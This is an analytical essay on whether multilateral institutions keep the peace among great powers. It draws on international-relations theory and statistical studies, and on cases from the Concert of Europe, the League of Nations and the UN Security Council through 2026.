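Mearsheimer's criticism is strongest against *collective security*, the idea behind the League of Nations and, in part, the UN. Members promise to treat an attack on any state as an attack on all of them and to respond together. This requires governments to fight distant wars in which they have little at stake, sometimes against their friends. Mearsheimer finds it hard to imagine the United States fighting Britain or Israel, even if the rest of the world called them aggressors. Collective security is also slow. The United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition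 that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and few countries would want to rely on help that might arrive months after they had lost.

Keohane and Martin expect states to cooperate only when they have significant interests in common. They do not defend collective security, which they say their theory never included. Guterres can therefore use their theory to argue that the UN helps rivals who both want to avoid a war, but not to argue that it could stop a great power that wants one.

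Keohane and Martin answer the rest of Mearsheimer's argument partly by pointing to his predictions. In 1990 he wrote that NATO might fall apart without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. By 1995 both were expanding. Keohane and Martin also ask why governments spend so much money and effort on institutions that supposedly make no difference. Waltz later argued that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep it. This fits the realist view well enough, but if so, the United States must have thought NATO gave it something its own power did not.

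Both sides agree that institutions reflect power, but they disagree about whether institutions have any effect of their own. To test this, Keohane and Martin suggest studying cases where power changes quickly while the institution stays the same, or comparing regions that face similar changes with different institutions. They also cite John Duffield, who found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces steadier than the balance of power could explain. This is decent evidence that institutions influence allies, but we can't infer much from it about rivals.

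### Do countries that share organisations fight less?

The idea that shared organisations help to keep the peace goes back to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. Russett, Oneal and Davis tested a modern version of it in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, using data from 1950 to 1985. For each pair of states, they counted the international organisations to which both belonged and checked whether the pair had a *militarised dispute*, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Pairs with more shared memberships had fewer disputes, even after the researchers allowed for relative power, alliances, shared borders and economic growth. Democracy and trade, the other two Kantian influences, each had a separate effect.

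*Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* casts doubt on this result, because what happens between one pair of states often depends on what happens between others. If a country invades its neighbour and 30 governments send troops against it, the data may show 30 disputes that all have the same cause. Once the study accounted for these connections and for geography, Kant's three factors lost most of their statistical power. It also tested how well the usual models predicted disputes outside the data used to build them, and concluded that they were fitted to quirks of that data rather than to general patterns.

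Counting memberships is a crude measure because it gives the International Coffee Organization as much weight as NATO. In a 2004 study, Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom found that organisations are more likely to reduce conflict if they were set up to deal with security or if their members want similar things.

The finding about mandates supports Guterres's argument, since the UN has a very broad security mandate, but the finding about cohesion does not, because the five countries with a veto disagree about many of the most serious conflicts. Cohesive members may also have had little to fight about in the first place.

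The evidence for peacekeeping is better. Virginia Page Fortna found that peace after a civil war lasts longer when peacekeepers are present, even though the UN tends to send them to the harder cases. Easier cases therefore do not seem to explain the longer peace. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon found that armed groups killed fewer civilians where the UN sent more troops and police. Peacekeepers' work includes watching ceasefire lines and reporting violations, which is the kind of monitoring that institutionalists recommend.

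Mearsheimer points out that traditional peacekeeping needs the consent of both sides and has no role in disputes between great powers. Peacekeeping can still lower the risk of a great-power war if it stops a local conflict from drawing in larger states.

### Does peace need both concentrated power and coordination?

Most studies test the effects of either power or institutions. A 2019 study by Daniel Geller and Konstantinos Travlos tests both together for 1816 to 2007, so it is the most direct statistical test of Guterres's warning.

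They measured power in three ways: the number of major powers, which ranged from four to eight; the leading power's share of their combined capabilities, which ranged from 24 to 60 per cent; and Ray and Singer's index of concentration. They then added a scale that Travlos had designed to measure *managerial coordination*, or how hard the major powers work together to make war less likely. Each year's score is the sum of three parts:

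- **Consultation (+1):** nearly all the major powers belong to an active security organisation, such as the UN, or have recently taken part in a large peace congress.
- **Inclusive alliance (+1):** nearly all of them belong to an alliance that is not aimed at another major power.
- **Adversarial alliance (−1.5):** at least two of them are allied against another.

These parts can add up to six different scores:

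| Score | Cooperative elements | Adversarial alliance | Example given in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | No | Europe, 1816–22 |
| 1 | One | No | Europe, 1841–53 |
| 0.5 | Both | Yes | Since 1995 |
| 0 | Neither | No | League of Nations, 1922–34 |
| −0.5 | One | Yes | Cold War détente, 1971–89 |
| −1.5 | Neither | Yes | Main Cold War years, 1950–70 |

Each of the 192 years is one observation. Geller and Travlos counted the wars between states that began in it, and added up the battle deaths, length and nation-months of the wars that ended in it. Travlos (2020), in *Publication Summary*, describes what they found when they tested each factor separately and then all four together:

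| | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| More major powers | More wars | Fewer battle deaths |
| Larger share for the leading power | Fewer wars | More battle deaths and nation-months |
| More concentrated power | Shorter wars | Fewer wars, battle deaths and nation-months |
| More coordination | Fewer wars and battle deaths | Fewer wars, battle deaths and nation-months |

Coordination also seemed to weaken the harmful effects of having more major powers, a weaker leading power or less concentrated power. Geller and Travlos concluded that a more peaceful world requires both concentrated power and cooperation among the major powers. Travlos infers that strong coordination could offset some of the danger as American power declines, but that institutions matter only when strong states are willing to uphold them. This backs Guterres on the value of coordination, but offers little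 support for speeding up the move to a multipolar world.

Coordination has the most consistent results in the table, while those for power are much less stable. A larger share for the leading power goes with fewer wars when tested separately but with deadlier ones when tested alongside the other factors. This is probably because the leader's share and the index of concentration overlap a good deal, which makes their effects hard to separate. Travlos's summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not show how much coordination would make up for a given loss of American power. "Requires" is also too strong, since the results suggest that both factors help, not that peace is impossible without one of them.

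Travlos (2020), in *Publication*, warns that the scale only ranks periods and does not measure the distance between them. Even the ranking depends on the penalty that Geller and Travlos chose for an adversarial alliance. They set it at 1.5 because they assumed that such an alliance does more harm than one cooperative element does good, but less than two do. With a penalty of 2.5, the years since 1995 would score −0.5 and rank below the League years instead of above them. With a penalty of 0.5, the détente years would score 0.5 and rank above the League years instead of below them.

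The years from 1950 to 1970 get the lowest possible score. That partly fits the record, since there were major wars in Korea and Vietnam, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. But the war that people feared most, between the United States and the Soviet Union, did not happen. Nuclear weapons are probably the main reason, and none of the four factors captures them.

The scale also leaves out much of what the superpowers did to avoid that war. In 1963 they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither agreement adds to the score, because it counts only organisations, congresses and alliances that include nearly all the major powers. The UN doesn't count in these years either, because communist China was not a member, though the other four major powers were. If the UN had counted, the score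 would have been −0.5, the same as for détente.

The score for détente is doubtful too. On this scale, an adversarial alliance before 1945 is a treaty that targets another major power. Such treaties later disappeared, so for the years after 1945 Geller and Travlos look for allies that share a strategic rival. They list no such case between 1973 and 1995, which should give most of the détente years a score of 1.

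Europe between 1880 and 1910 scores 0.5, the same as the world since 1995, because it had cooperative elements alongside hostile alliances. The scale measures only whether the major powers belong to some shared arrangement, so it rates a permanent UN with its own staff much like the occasional conferences of the earlier period. It therefore cannot test Guterres's claim that institutions have to be *strong*.

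Geller and Travlos also cannot easily show that coordination causes peace. In *From warmongers to peacebuilders*, Travlos (2014) argued that major powers began to coordinate because their rulers feared that another great war would threaten their position at home, as the Napoleonic Wars had. If he is right, fear of war may have produced both the coordination and the peace, in which case coordination would do less to keep the peace without that fear.

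The claim that concentrated power is safer is also disputed. *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found that wars were most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration and rarer when power was very concentrated or widely spread. If this pattern holds, the early stages of a move away from American dominance could be more dangerous than the later ones.

In his 2014 dissertation, Travlos found that between 1816 and 2001, two states were less likely to have a military conflict when the major powers coordinated more closely. He found that this was probably more because the major powers refused diplomatic and military support to states that wanted to use force than because they threatened to intervene. Major powers can refuse support without a strong organisation, but each must believe that its rivals will restrain their own friends too.

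## What did multipolar Europe show between 1815 and 1939?

Europe's great powers lived under three different arrangements in these years. In the Concert of Europe, they consulted one another but had few written rules. From 1871 to 1914, they had conferences and a court of arbitration, alongside opposing alliances. After the First World War, they had the League of Nations, with a founding treaty, a permanent staff and members from most of the world. They avoided war with one another for 39 years under the first arrangement, 43 under the second and about 20 under the third. The peace was shortest under the most elaborate institution, which counts against Guterres's view, although the League also faced harder problems.

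### Who ran the Concert, and by what rules?

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Concert after defeating Napoleon. In November 1815 they promised to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. In 1818 they admitted France, the country they had just beaten. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, reduces the arrangement to four rules:

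- The great powers have a special status and decide the most important questions for everyone.
- None of them changes Europe's borders without consulting the others.
- They meet when a dispute threatens the peace.
- They favour conservative governments over revolutionary ones, a rule that Britain never fully accepted.

The Concert had no headquarters or staff. Lascurettes lists 26 meetings between 1814 and 1913. Rulers and foreign ministers attended the early ones, but after 1822 they mostly sent ambassadors. Müller (2019) notes in *The Concert of Europe* that no member had a veto, so a power that disliked a decision could stay out and let the others act. It could still try to block the decision by threatening war. According to Security History Network (2019), the theorist Hedley Bull described the powers' attitude to the rest of Europe as a "custodial duty".

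The powers also used alliances to restrain each other, which was unusual. In the eighteenth century, states mostly formed alliances against an enemy. McMillan (2007), in *The Conduct of Conduct*, finds that after 1815 they often formed them to restrain the ally. When Russia seemed ready to fight the Ottoman Empire over the Greek revolt, for example, Britain decided to work with Russia to keep it from acting alone. Russia and the Ottomans still went to war in 1828, but Russia stopped well short of destroying the empire. McMillan says that such efforts very often failed.

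### How did the Concert settle the Belgian crisis?

In 1815 the powers joined Belgium to the Netherlands under a Dutch king, William I, as a barrier against France. The 3.5 million Belgians got only as many seats in parliament as the 2.5 million Dutch, and they had to share a Dutch debt 12 times the size of their own. They revolted in August 1830 and controlled nearly all of Belgium by the end of October. William asked the powers for military help. Prussia moved troops to the border, and France made clear that it would respond if Prussia went in. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, a 2025 study based largely on diplomatic archives, describes what happened next.

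According to Fuehr, a German writer on Belgian neutrality, the five powers opened a conference in London on 4 November 1830, partly with envoys who were already there to deal with Greece. They told both sides to stop fighting, and in December they agreed to separate Belgium from the Netherlands. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia would have preferred to crush the Belgian revolt, but an uprising in Poland at the end of November kept his army busy. In January 1831 the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, proposed making Belgium permanently neutral. The French envoy argued for some territory in return but got none.

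The Belgians then chose a son of the French king as king. Palmerston said Britain would treat this as grounds for war, and France withdrew its support. In June the throne went instead to Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince related to the British royal family, after the conference had offered Belgium better terms. William rejected these terms and invaded in August. A French army drove him out, and France then tried to get land and the destruction of border fortresses before its soldiers left. Britain was prepared to force them out, so France withdrew them and accepted the demolition of only some of the fortresses.

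In October the conference wrote new terms that gave the Dutch more land. Belgium reluctantly accepted them, but William refused, and Russia, Austria and Prussia put off ratifying the treaty. Britain had been paying Russia on the condition that Belgium and the Netherlands stayed together. To win Russia over, Palmerston offered to continue the payments if Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence, a tactic institutionalists now call issue linkage.

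William still held the fortress at Antwerp. When Britain and France decided to remove him by force, Russia withdrew from the conference but did not fight. The British and French navies blockaded the Dutch coast, and a French army captured the fortress in December 1832. William held out until 1838. In the final treaty, signed in April 1839, the powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and cut its share of the debt from 8.4 million florins a year to 5 million.

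It took the Concert nearly nine years, two French invasions, a naval blockade and repeated threats of war to settle Belgium's future. But neither invasion started a European war, because the other powers knew from the talks what the French army was there to do and when it was supposed to leave.

### Did shared norms or self-interest keep the peace?

In *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, the historian Schroeder argues that most governments supported the settlement of 1815 because they had learned that war and expansion could not make them secure. He says they still competed, but for influence rather than for land or the destruction of a rival.

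Jervis (1985), in *From Balance to Concert*, argues that concerts form only after a long war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. Such a war leaves the winners with close ties, a common fear of the loser and a strong wish to avoid another war. It also changes their payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because a serious quarrel among them might give the loser another chance to dominate.

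Suppose the fear of another great war lowers the payoff for mutual cheating from 1 to −3, and the payoff for cheating a cooperating partner from 5 to 4. If cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.84 to about 0.61. As memories of the war fade, the payoffs return to normal and the concert decays. Jervis counts only three modern concerts: 1815 to 1854 (strongest until 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946.

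Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, doubts that war-weariness lasts that long and sees no need to assume that governments had changed their values. In his view, the winners drew the 1815 map so that any important change would hurt a group of states strong enough to prevent it. Britain and Russia, the two strongest powers, got most of what they wanted. France and Prussia were less content, but their neighbours had good reason to resist them. No state had to defend the whole settlement. Britain said in 1818 that the treaties did not oblige anyone to enforce them, and that states harmed by a violation could decide whether to act.

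Belgium fits this account well. Prussia stayed out because France threatened to fight, and France gave up its claims because the other four powers opposed them. Slantchev also expects discontented states to test from time to time whether the others would still resist. France did so in 1840, when it supported the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan and mobilised close to half a million soldiers. The other four powers stayed united, and France backed down. After 1848, Prussia tried to reorganise Germany under its own leadership but gave way to an Austrian ultimatum.

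Deterrence explains Russia's restraint less well. By Slantchev's own estimate, Russia was stronger than any other continental state and perhaps than any two combined. Mearsheimer's view of unbalanced multipolarity, as summarised in *Defensive Realism and the Concert of Europe*, implies that Russia should have tried to dominate Europe, but it did not. When the Greeks revolted in 1821, no coalition was likely to fight for the Ottomans, yet Tsar Alexander I waited for the other powers' approval and never intervened.

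Slantchev argues that Russia showed restraint because it was satisfied with what it had. Like Organski's theory, this explanation could be circular. But Slantchev's evidence that Russia was satisfied predates that restraint, since Russia had already got its way over Poland at the peace talks in Vienna.

He treats the meetings as a way for states to coordinate and to make their threats clear. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, whom Lascurettes quotes, objects that the leaders of 1815 added a promise to consult because they did not trust the new map to keep the peace by itself. Both are probably right. The map gave Britain a reason to care about Belgium, but Britain could not tell from it whether a French army was coming to help the Belgians or to stay.

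It is also unclear how multipolar this Europe was. Schroeder thinks Britain and Russia were so much stronger and safer than the other three great powers that they had a *dual hegemony*, which was tolerable because they seldom used it. If he is right, the Concert's success supports Waltz's case for two dominant powers as well as Guterres's case for cooperation among many.

### Who paid for the peace?

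In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed the right to use force to reverse revolutions abroad that threatened neighbouring states. Austria suppressed revolts in Naples and Piedmont the next year, and France did the same in Spain in 1823. Britain objected to the general principle but not to Austria's action in Naples, which it saw as Austria's business. Russia crushed the Polish uprising of 1830–31 without serious opposition from the other powers.

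Small states had little say. William could not sit at the London conference as an equal, and Belgium had to accept worse terms after the Dutch army defeated it. Müller thinks small states still benefited from the stability. Lascurettes cites data showing that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, although the data must leave out the Free City of Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846.

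Schroeder does not think the repression was essential to the peace. He distinguishes the rules for relations between states from the Austrian chancellor Metternich's policy of trying to prevent political change within them. In practice, the two became hard to separate because Metternich used the treaties to justify repression. That discredited the settlement among liberals and nationalists and kept arrangements in Germany, Italy and Poland from adapting. The Concert could still manage crises, but it did less and less about their causes.

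### Why did the Concert give way?

Lascurettes traces the decline to the revolutions of 1848, which drove Metternich from office and brought in leaders who had to give more weight to public opinion. The Crimean War then made the decline obvious. Russia quarrelled with France over the rights of Christians in the Ottoman Empire and occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube in July 1853. The other four powers drafted a compromise, but it failed, and in 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia. After losing, Russia had to accept a ban on warships in the Black Sea.

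Müller sees the Crimean War as two members of the Concert restraining a third. Slantchev thinks Napoleon III used the quarrel to break up the coalition that had contained France. The peace terms humiliated Russia, which stopped defending the 1815 settlement and began trying to change it.

In 1848 Prussia supported a revolt against Denmark in the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Russia, with British and French support, warned Prussia off, and a conference in London later restored the old arrangement. In 1864 Prussia attacked Denmark again. The powers held another conference in London, but Russia no longer opposed Prussia, and Denmark lost both duchies. The comparison is imperfect because Austria fought on Prussia's side in 1864. But the powers held a conference both times, so the conference cannot explain the different outcomes.

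Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Müller, citing the historian Matthias Schulz, notes that the powers met most often between 1849 and 1869, a period that includes most of these wars. Frequent meetings may therefore signal trouble rather than a healthy institution.

### Did Europe lack multilateral institutions before 1914?

When Guterres claimed in 2025 that Europe had lacked multilateral institutions, he overlooked the Concert of Europe as well as the court in The Hague. Müller argues that the Concert lasted until the eve of the First World War. Jervis does not apply the name to the late nineteenth century because he thinks governments had gone back to pursuing their own interests, but he does not dispute that they met.

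At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the other powers made Russia give up some of its gains from defeating the Ottomans. They also let Austria-Hungary occupy Bosnia. Another Berlin conference, in 1884–85, set rules for claiming land in Africa, and Müller credits it with preventing a clash between European states at the expense of the Africans whose land they divided. But Lascurettes lists no further meeting until 1906, when the powers met at Algeciras in Spain to settle a dispute over Morocco. By then they had formed two groups, with Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in one and France, Russia and, more loosely, Britain in the other.

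The Hague conferences were closer to a modern universal institution. Tsar Nicholas II called the first, which was held in 1899 and attended by 26 states. The second, in 1907, was attended by 44. The states agreed on laws of war and set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was really a list of judges from which two governments could choose. They failed to agree on arms limits. Müller blames Britain in particular for resisting Russian proposals for such limits, though Germany was at least as opposed in 1899. The 1907 conference also failed to make arbitration compulsory, largely because Germany opposed it.

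The new procedures worked when both sides wanted to avoid war. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain came close to war with Russia, but the two governments set up an international inquiry under a procedure from the 1899 conference, and Russia paid compensation.

The best evidence against Guterres's version of history is the London conference of 1912–13. Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro had driven the Ottomans out of most of the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary was determined to keep Serbia from the Adriatic. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, brought together the ambassadors of the other five great powers. They agreed to create an independent Albania, which kept Serbia from the coast. When Montenegro seized the Albanian town of Scutari, the powers sent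 warships, and Montenegro gave it up. Germany urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint, and Russia did the same with Serbia.

### Why did Grey's conference not meet in July 1914?

A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Serbia accepted most of them and offered to refer the rest to the court in The Hague or to the great powers. On 26 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that the ambassadors of Germany, France and Italy meet him in London to look for a settlement. France and Italy agreed. Germany refused the next day, and on 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. The tsar then suggested to the German emperor that they send the dispute to The Hague, and the German government rejected that too.

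The proposal failed mainly because Austria-Hungary did not want a settlement. Its leaders had written the demands expecting Serbia to reject them, and Germany had promised its support in early July. Austria-Hungary had also learned from the previous year to prefer ultimatums to conferences. The London conference had taken months and left Serbia much larger, but when Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum in October 1913, Serbian troops left Albania within days.

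Germany also expected a conference to go against it. At Algeciras, only one of the other great powers, Austria-Hungary, had supported it. In Grey's proposed meeting, it would have faced Britain, France and Italy, an ally it did not trust. Its foreign minister called the plan a court of arbitration, and no rule obliged Germany to attend. A treaty requiring states to wait even a few weeks before going to war might have helped more than another forum for talks, but Austria-Hungary could have broken that as well.

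### What explains the war that followed?

EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, argues that the crisis would not have spread without the chain of alliances, mobilisations and declarations of war. The alliances help to explain why a Balkan dispute drew in France, but they were less automatic than this suggests. Russia had no treaty obliging it to defend Serbia, Britain had none obliging it to defend France or Russia, and Italy stayed neutral despite its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary.

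German fear of Russia explains more. Russia was due to finish a large expansion of its army in 1917, and German generals thought they had a better chance of winning before then. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. It explains why Germany accepted the risk of a wider war, though not why the crisis came in July 1914 rather than a year earlier.

Mobilisation plans explain the speed of the last few days before war broke out in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could get its army into position, and the plan required German troops to cross into Belgium almost at once. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals believed that every day of talks reduced their chances. But Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary, and Austria-Hungary had issued its ultimatum to Serbia, before anyone was under this kind of pressure.

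Some historians emphasise domestic politics. German conservatives feared the socialists, who had become the largest party in parliament in 1912, and Austria-Hungary feared that Serbia would encourage its Slavic population to break away. Austria-Hungary's fear clearly mattered, but the German conservatives' fear is more doubtful as a reason for war, since the German chancellor expected a war to strengthen the socialists.

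The decisions in Vienna and Berlin seem the most important cause of the First World War, because they turned an assassination into a war with Serbia and ruled out the usual way of stopping it. Müller suggests that people had also become complacent because diplomats had found a way out of each previous crisis.

A treaty made under the Concert of Europe helped bring Britain into the First World War. *Primary Documents*, an online collection of texts, describes Article 7 of the 1839 treaty as binding Britain to guard Belgium's neutrality. Germany asked Britain to ignore this "scrap of paper", which Prussia had also signed. Britain refused and entered the war on 4 August 1914. The guarantee had not deterred Germany from invading Belgium, but it helped to turn a continental war into a much larger one.

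### Why did the League of Nations fail?

US President Woodrow Wilson wanted the League to be the opposite of the Concert, according to Lascurettes. Small states got a vote, and members promised to respect each other's territory. If one broke the rules by going to war, the rest were supposed to cut off trade with it at once. But most decisions had to be unanimous, and in 1921 the members agreed that each could judge for itself whether another had broken the rules.

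The League grew to 58 members but never included all seven great powers. It came closest between 1926 and 1933, when five belonged. Only Britain and France were members throughout. The US Senate refused to let the United States join. Germany joined in 1926, and both Germany and Japan announced their departure in 1933. The Soviet Union joined in 1934, but the League expelled it in 1939. Italy left in 1937.

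The League of Nations could be effective against a small state. When Greece invaded Bulgaria in 1925 after a border shooting, its Council told Greece to withdraw, and Greece did so within days and paid compensation. The great powers on the Council agreed, and Greece could not defy them.

Manchuria, in north-eastern China, was a much harder case for the League. In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of their own railway there, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw its troops, but the one vote against was Japan's, so the decision was not binding. The League sent a commission of inquiry, which reached Manchuria in April 1932, after Japan had set up a puppet state. When the Assembly accepted the commission's report by 42 votes to 1 in February 1933, Japan walked out and kept Manchuria.

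The League took 17 months to reach this verdict, but the Ethiopian case suggests that a faster one would not have been enough. Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, on 3 October 1935, and the Council declared Italy the aggressor four days later. By mid-November members had banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying its goods. But they did not ban oil sales, which the Italian army could not do without, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships.

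Britain and France held back because they wanted Italy's help against Hitler. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed to give Italy much of Ethiopia, and dropped the plan only after a newspaper published it. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo, which Britain and France never imposed, would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have exaggerated, and the United States could have sold him oil anyway, since it did not belong to the League.

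In prisoner's dilemma terms, the League detected cheating well enough, since everyone knew what Italy had done. But the members who could have punished Italy decided that doing so would do them more harm than good, as Mearsheimer's criticism of collective security would predict. The Concert of Europe had avoided this problem by expecting less of its members. Britain and France intervened in Belgium because it was next door, and nobody asked Austria to join them.

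### Did the institutions make the difference?

A common body met in most of these crises, whether or not it settled them:

| Crisis | Did a common body meet? | Which powers were willing to enforce a settlement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1830–39 | Yes | Britain and France | Settled |
| Schleswig-Holstein, 1848–52 | Yes | Russia, with British and French support | Settled |
| Schleswig-Holstein, 1864 | Yes | None | Denmark lost both duchies |
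| Balkans, 1912–13 | Yes | All six, to varying degrees | No great-power war |
| Serbia, July 1914 | No, Germany refused | None before the fighting began | World war |
| Manchuria, 1931–33 | Yes | None | Japan kept it |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | Britain and France, only in part | Italy conquered it |

The results follow the third column much more closely than the second. This comparison could be circular, since it is easy to judge the powers willing whenever things turned out well. But in several cases the evidence predates the outcome, such as Russia's warning to Prussia in 1848 and the decision to leave oil out of the sanctions on Italy. These seven crises are among the best known, and a list of quieter disputes would probably make institutions look better. The inquiry into the North Sea shooting, for instance, may have prevented a war that neither side wanted.

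Willingness and institutions are not completely separate. The powers learned at regular meetings what the others would tolerate, and without those meetings France might have misjudged Britain over Belgium. A good institution can make a willing government more effective, but none of these cases shows an institution making an unwilling great power give up something it badly wanted.

Guterres is therefore right that pre-war Europe lacked effective institutions, but the word "effective" leaves most of the problem unexplained. The diplomatic system that failed in 1914 had worked the year before, with the same British foreign secretary in charge. The League's failure also suggests that a universal body with better rules would not have been enough. Guterres could fairly reply that the United States never joined the League, while the UN includes all the main powers, though the veto is one of the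 concessions needed to keep them.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a world with nuclear weapons. Jervis's theory gives some grounds for optimism. The Concert depended on memories of a terrible war, which faded, whereas nuclear weapons constantly remind leaders how destructive the next war would be. Great powers may therefore have a lasting reason to cooperate without fighting a war first.

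Slantchev's theory is less encouraging. The winners of 1815 could redraw the map because they had defeated France, and no one can defeat a nuclear power that way without risking destruction. Land also contributes less to national power than it did then, so redrawing borders would settle less. Slantchev adds that the UN Charter's ban on changing borders by force could hinder adjustments like those the Concert made, though most small states would want to keep the ban for that reason.

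The Concert was also a European arrangement with five members, most of which had fought on the same side. Müller points to several overlapping nuclear rivalries today, including those of the United States with Russia and China, China with India, and India with Pakistan. A step that reassures one rival may alarm another.

The crisis of 1914 may be the most relevant of the three cases because it shows what happens when military plans leave no time for talks. Grey had two days between his proposal and Austria-Hungary's declaration of war. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, so leaders would have to agree before a crisis on how to communicate and which actions to avoid.

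## How weak are multilateral institutions today?

Governments today have hundreds of international bodies to turn to, far more than in 1914, but these bodies may still be weak if states rarely use them, don't pay for them, leave them or break their rules. The UN has clearly weakened in use and funding since 2021. The United States accounts for most of the recent withdrawals from international bodies. Whether states obey the rules less than before is harder to judge, because powerful states have always broken rules when it suited them.

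### How much do states use the Security Council?

The Council adopted 57 resolutions in 2021 and fewer in each year since. The 44 it adopted in 2025 were the fewest since 1991, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The total for 2026 will almost certainly be lower. The resolution described in allAfrica's *UN Security Council Renews Al-Shabaab Sanctions, Tightens Measures Against Weapons and Financing* (2026), from 30 November, was the 28th of the year by the Council's sequential numbering.

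| Period | Resolutions | Share adopted unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–23, yearly average | 59 | 84% |
| 2024 | 46 | 65% |
| 2025 | 44 | 61% |
| 2026, to 30 November | 28 | 57% (January to June only) |

The Council still passes more resolutions a year than it did during the Cold War, when it averaged about 15. Part of the recent fall is harmless, because closed missions no longer need resolutions to renew them. The loss of unanimity is harder to attribute to harmless causes, although the 2026 figure covers only 14 resolutions, so one more or one fewer unanimous vote would change it by seven points.

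The number of vetoes is a misleading measure of deadlock in the UN Security Council. Permanent members cast eight in 2024, on seven drafts, which was the most since 1986. They cast only four in 2025, the fewest since 2021, according to the United Nations (2026). But governments often drop a draft when they expect a veto. In May 2026 the United States and Bahrain had a draft ready on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, apparently with 138 co-sponsors. They never put it to a vote because China and Russia objected, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the occupied Palestinian territory.

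The UN Security Council can still agree when no permanent member has an ally to protect. In June all 15 members backed a resolution, with 153 co-sponsors, on punishing crimes against peacekeepers. A November resolution on sanctions against the Somali militant group Al-Shabaab was also unanimous.

### How does the veto work?

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, and it fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. A permanent member's abstention does not block it, and the veto does not apply to votes on procedure.

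On 30 October 2026 the UN Security Council failed to adopt either of two draft resolutions on Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975 (Boston 25 News, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). The American draft supported Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission at the end of April 2027. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. It fell short of the nine votes needed to pass, so the American vote against it did not count as a veto.

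Either draft would have kept the mission open for at least six more months. Neither passed, so the mission's mandate ran out the next day and it began to wind down on 1 November, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). The veto therefore favours whatever happens if the Council does nothing. Deadlock closes peacekeeping missions, because their mandates expire unless the Council renews them, but it leaves sanctions with no end date in place.

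The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to use the veto to their advantage. Under their "snapback" rule, if one party complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned.

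But China and Russia say the move was invalid and the sanctions no longer exist. In September 2026 they vetoed another year of work for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia had already used a veto in 2024 to end 14 years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Such panels do the kind of monitoring that institutionalists value most.

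The Iran dispute has also disrupted the Security Council's work on other subjects. Council members choose the chairs of all their sanctions committees and working groups by consensus, as one package, so disagreement over the Iran committee left them all without chairs for at least the first half of 2026. In News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*, India's ambassador calls this kind of blocking a disguised veto. Any of the 15 members can use it, unlike the formal veto, which only the permanent members hold.

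Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, in the hope that permanent members would be more careful if they had to explain themselves. India says they used the veto 18 times between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four times in the previous two years. Russia invaded Ukraine just before the later period and the war in Gaza began during it, so the rise does not prove that the debates are useless, but it suggests that embarrassment is a weak deterrent when a government cares about the outcome.

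### Why can't the members reform the Council?

To amend the UN Charter, two-thirds of members (129 of 193) have to vote for the change and ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States have done this only three times, most recently in 1973, as Mishra notes in *Wars and geopolitical divisions constitute 'dangerous erosion' of world order*. One of those amendments enlarged the Council from 11 members to 15.

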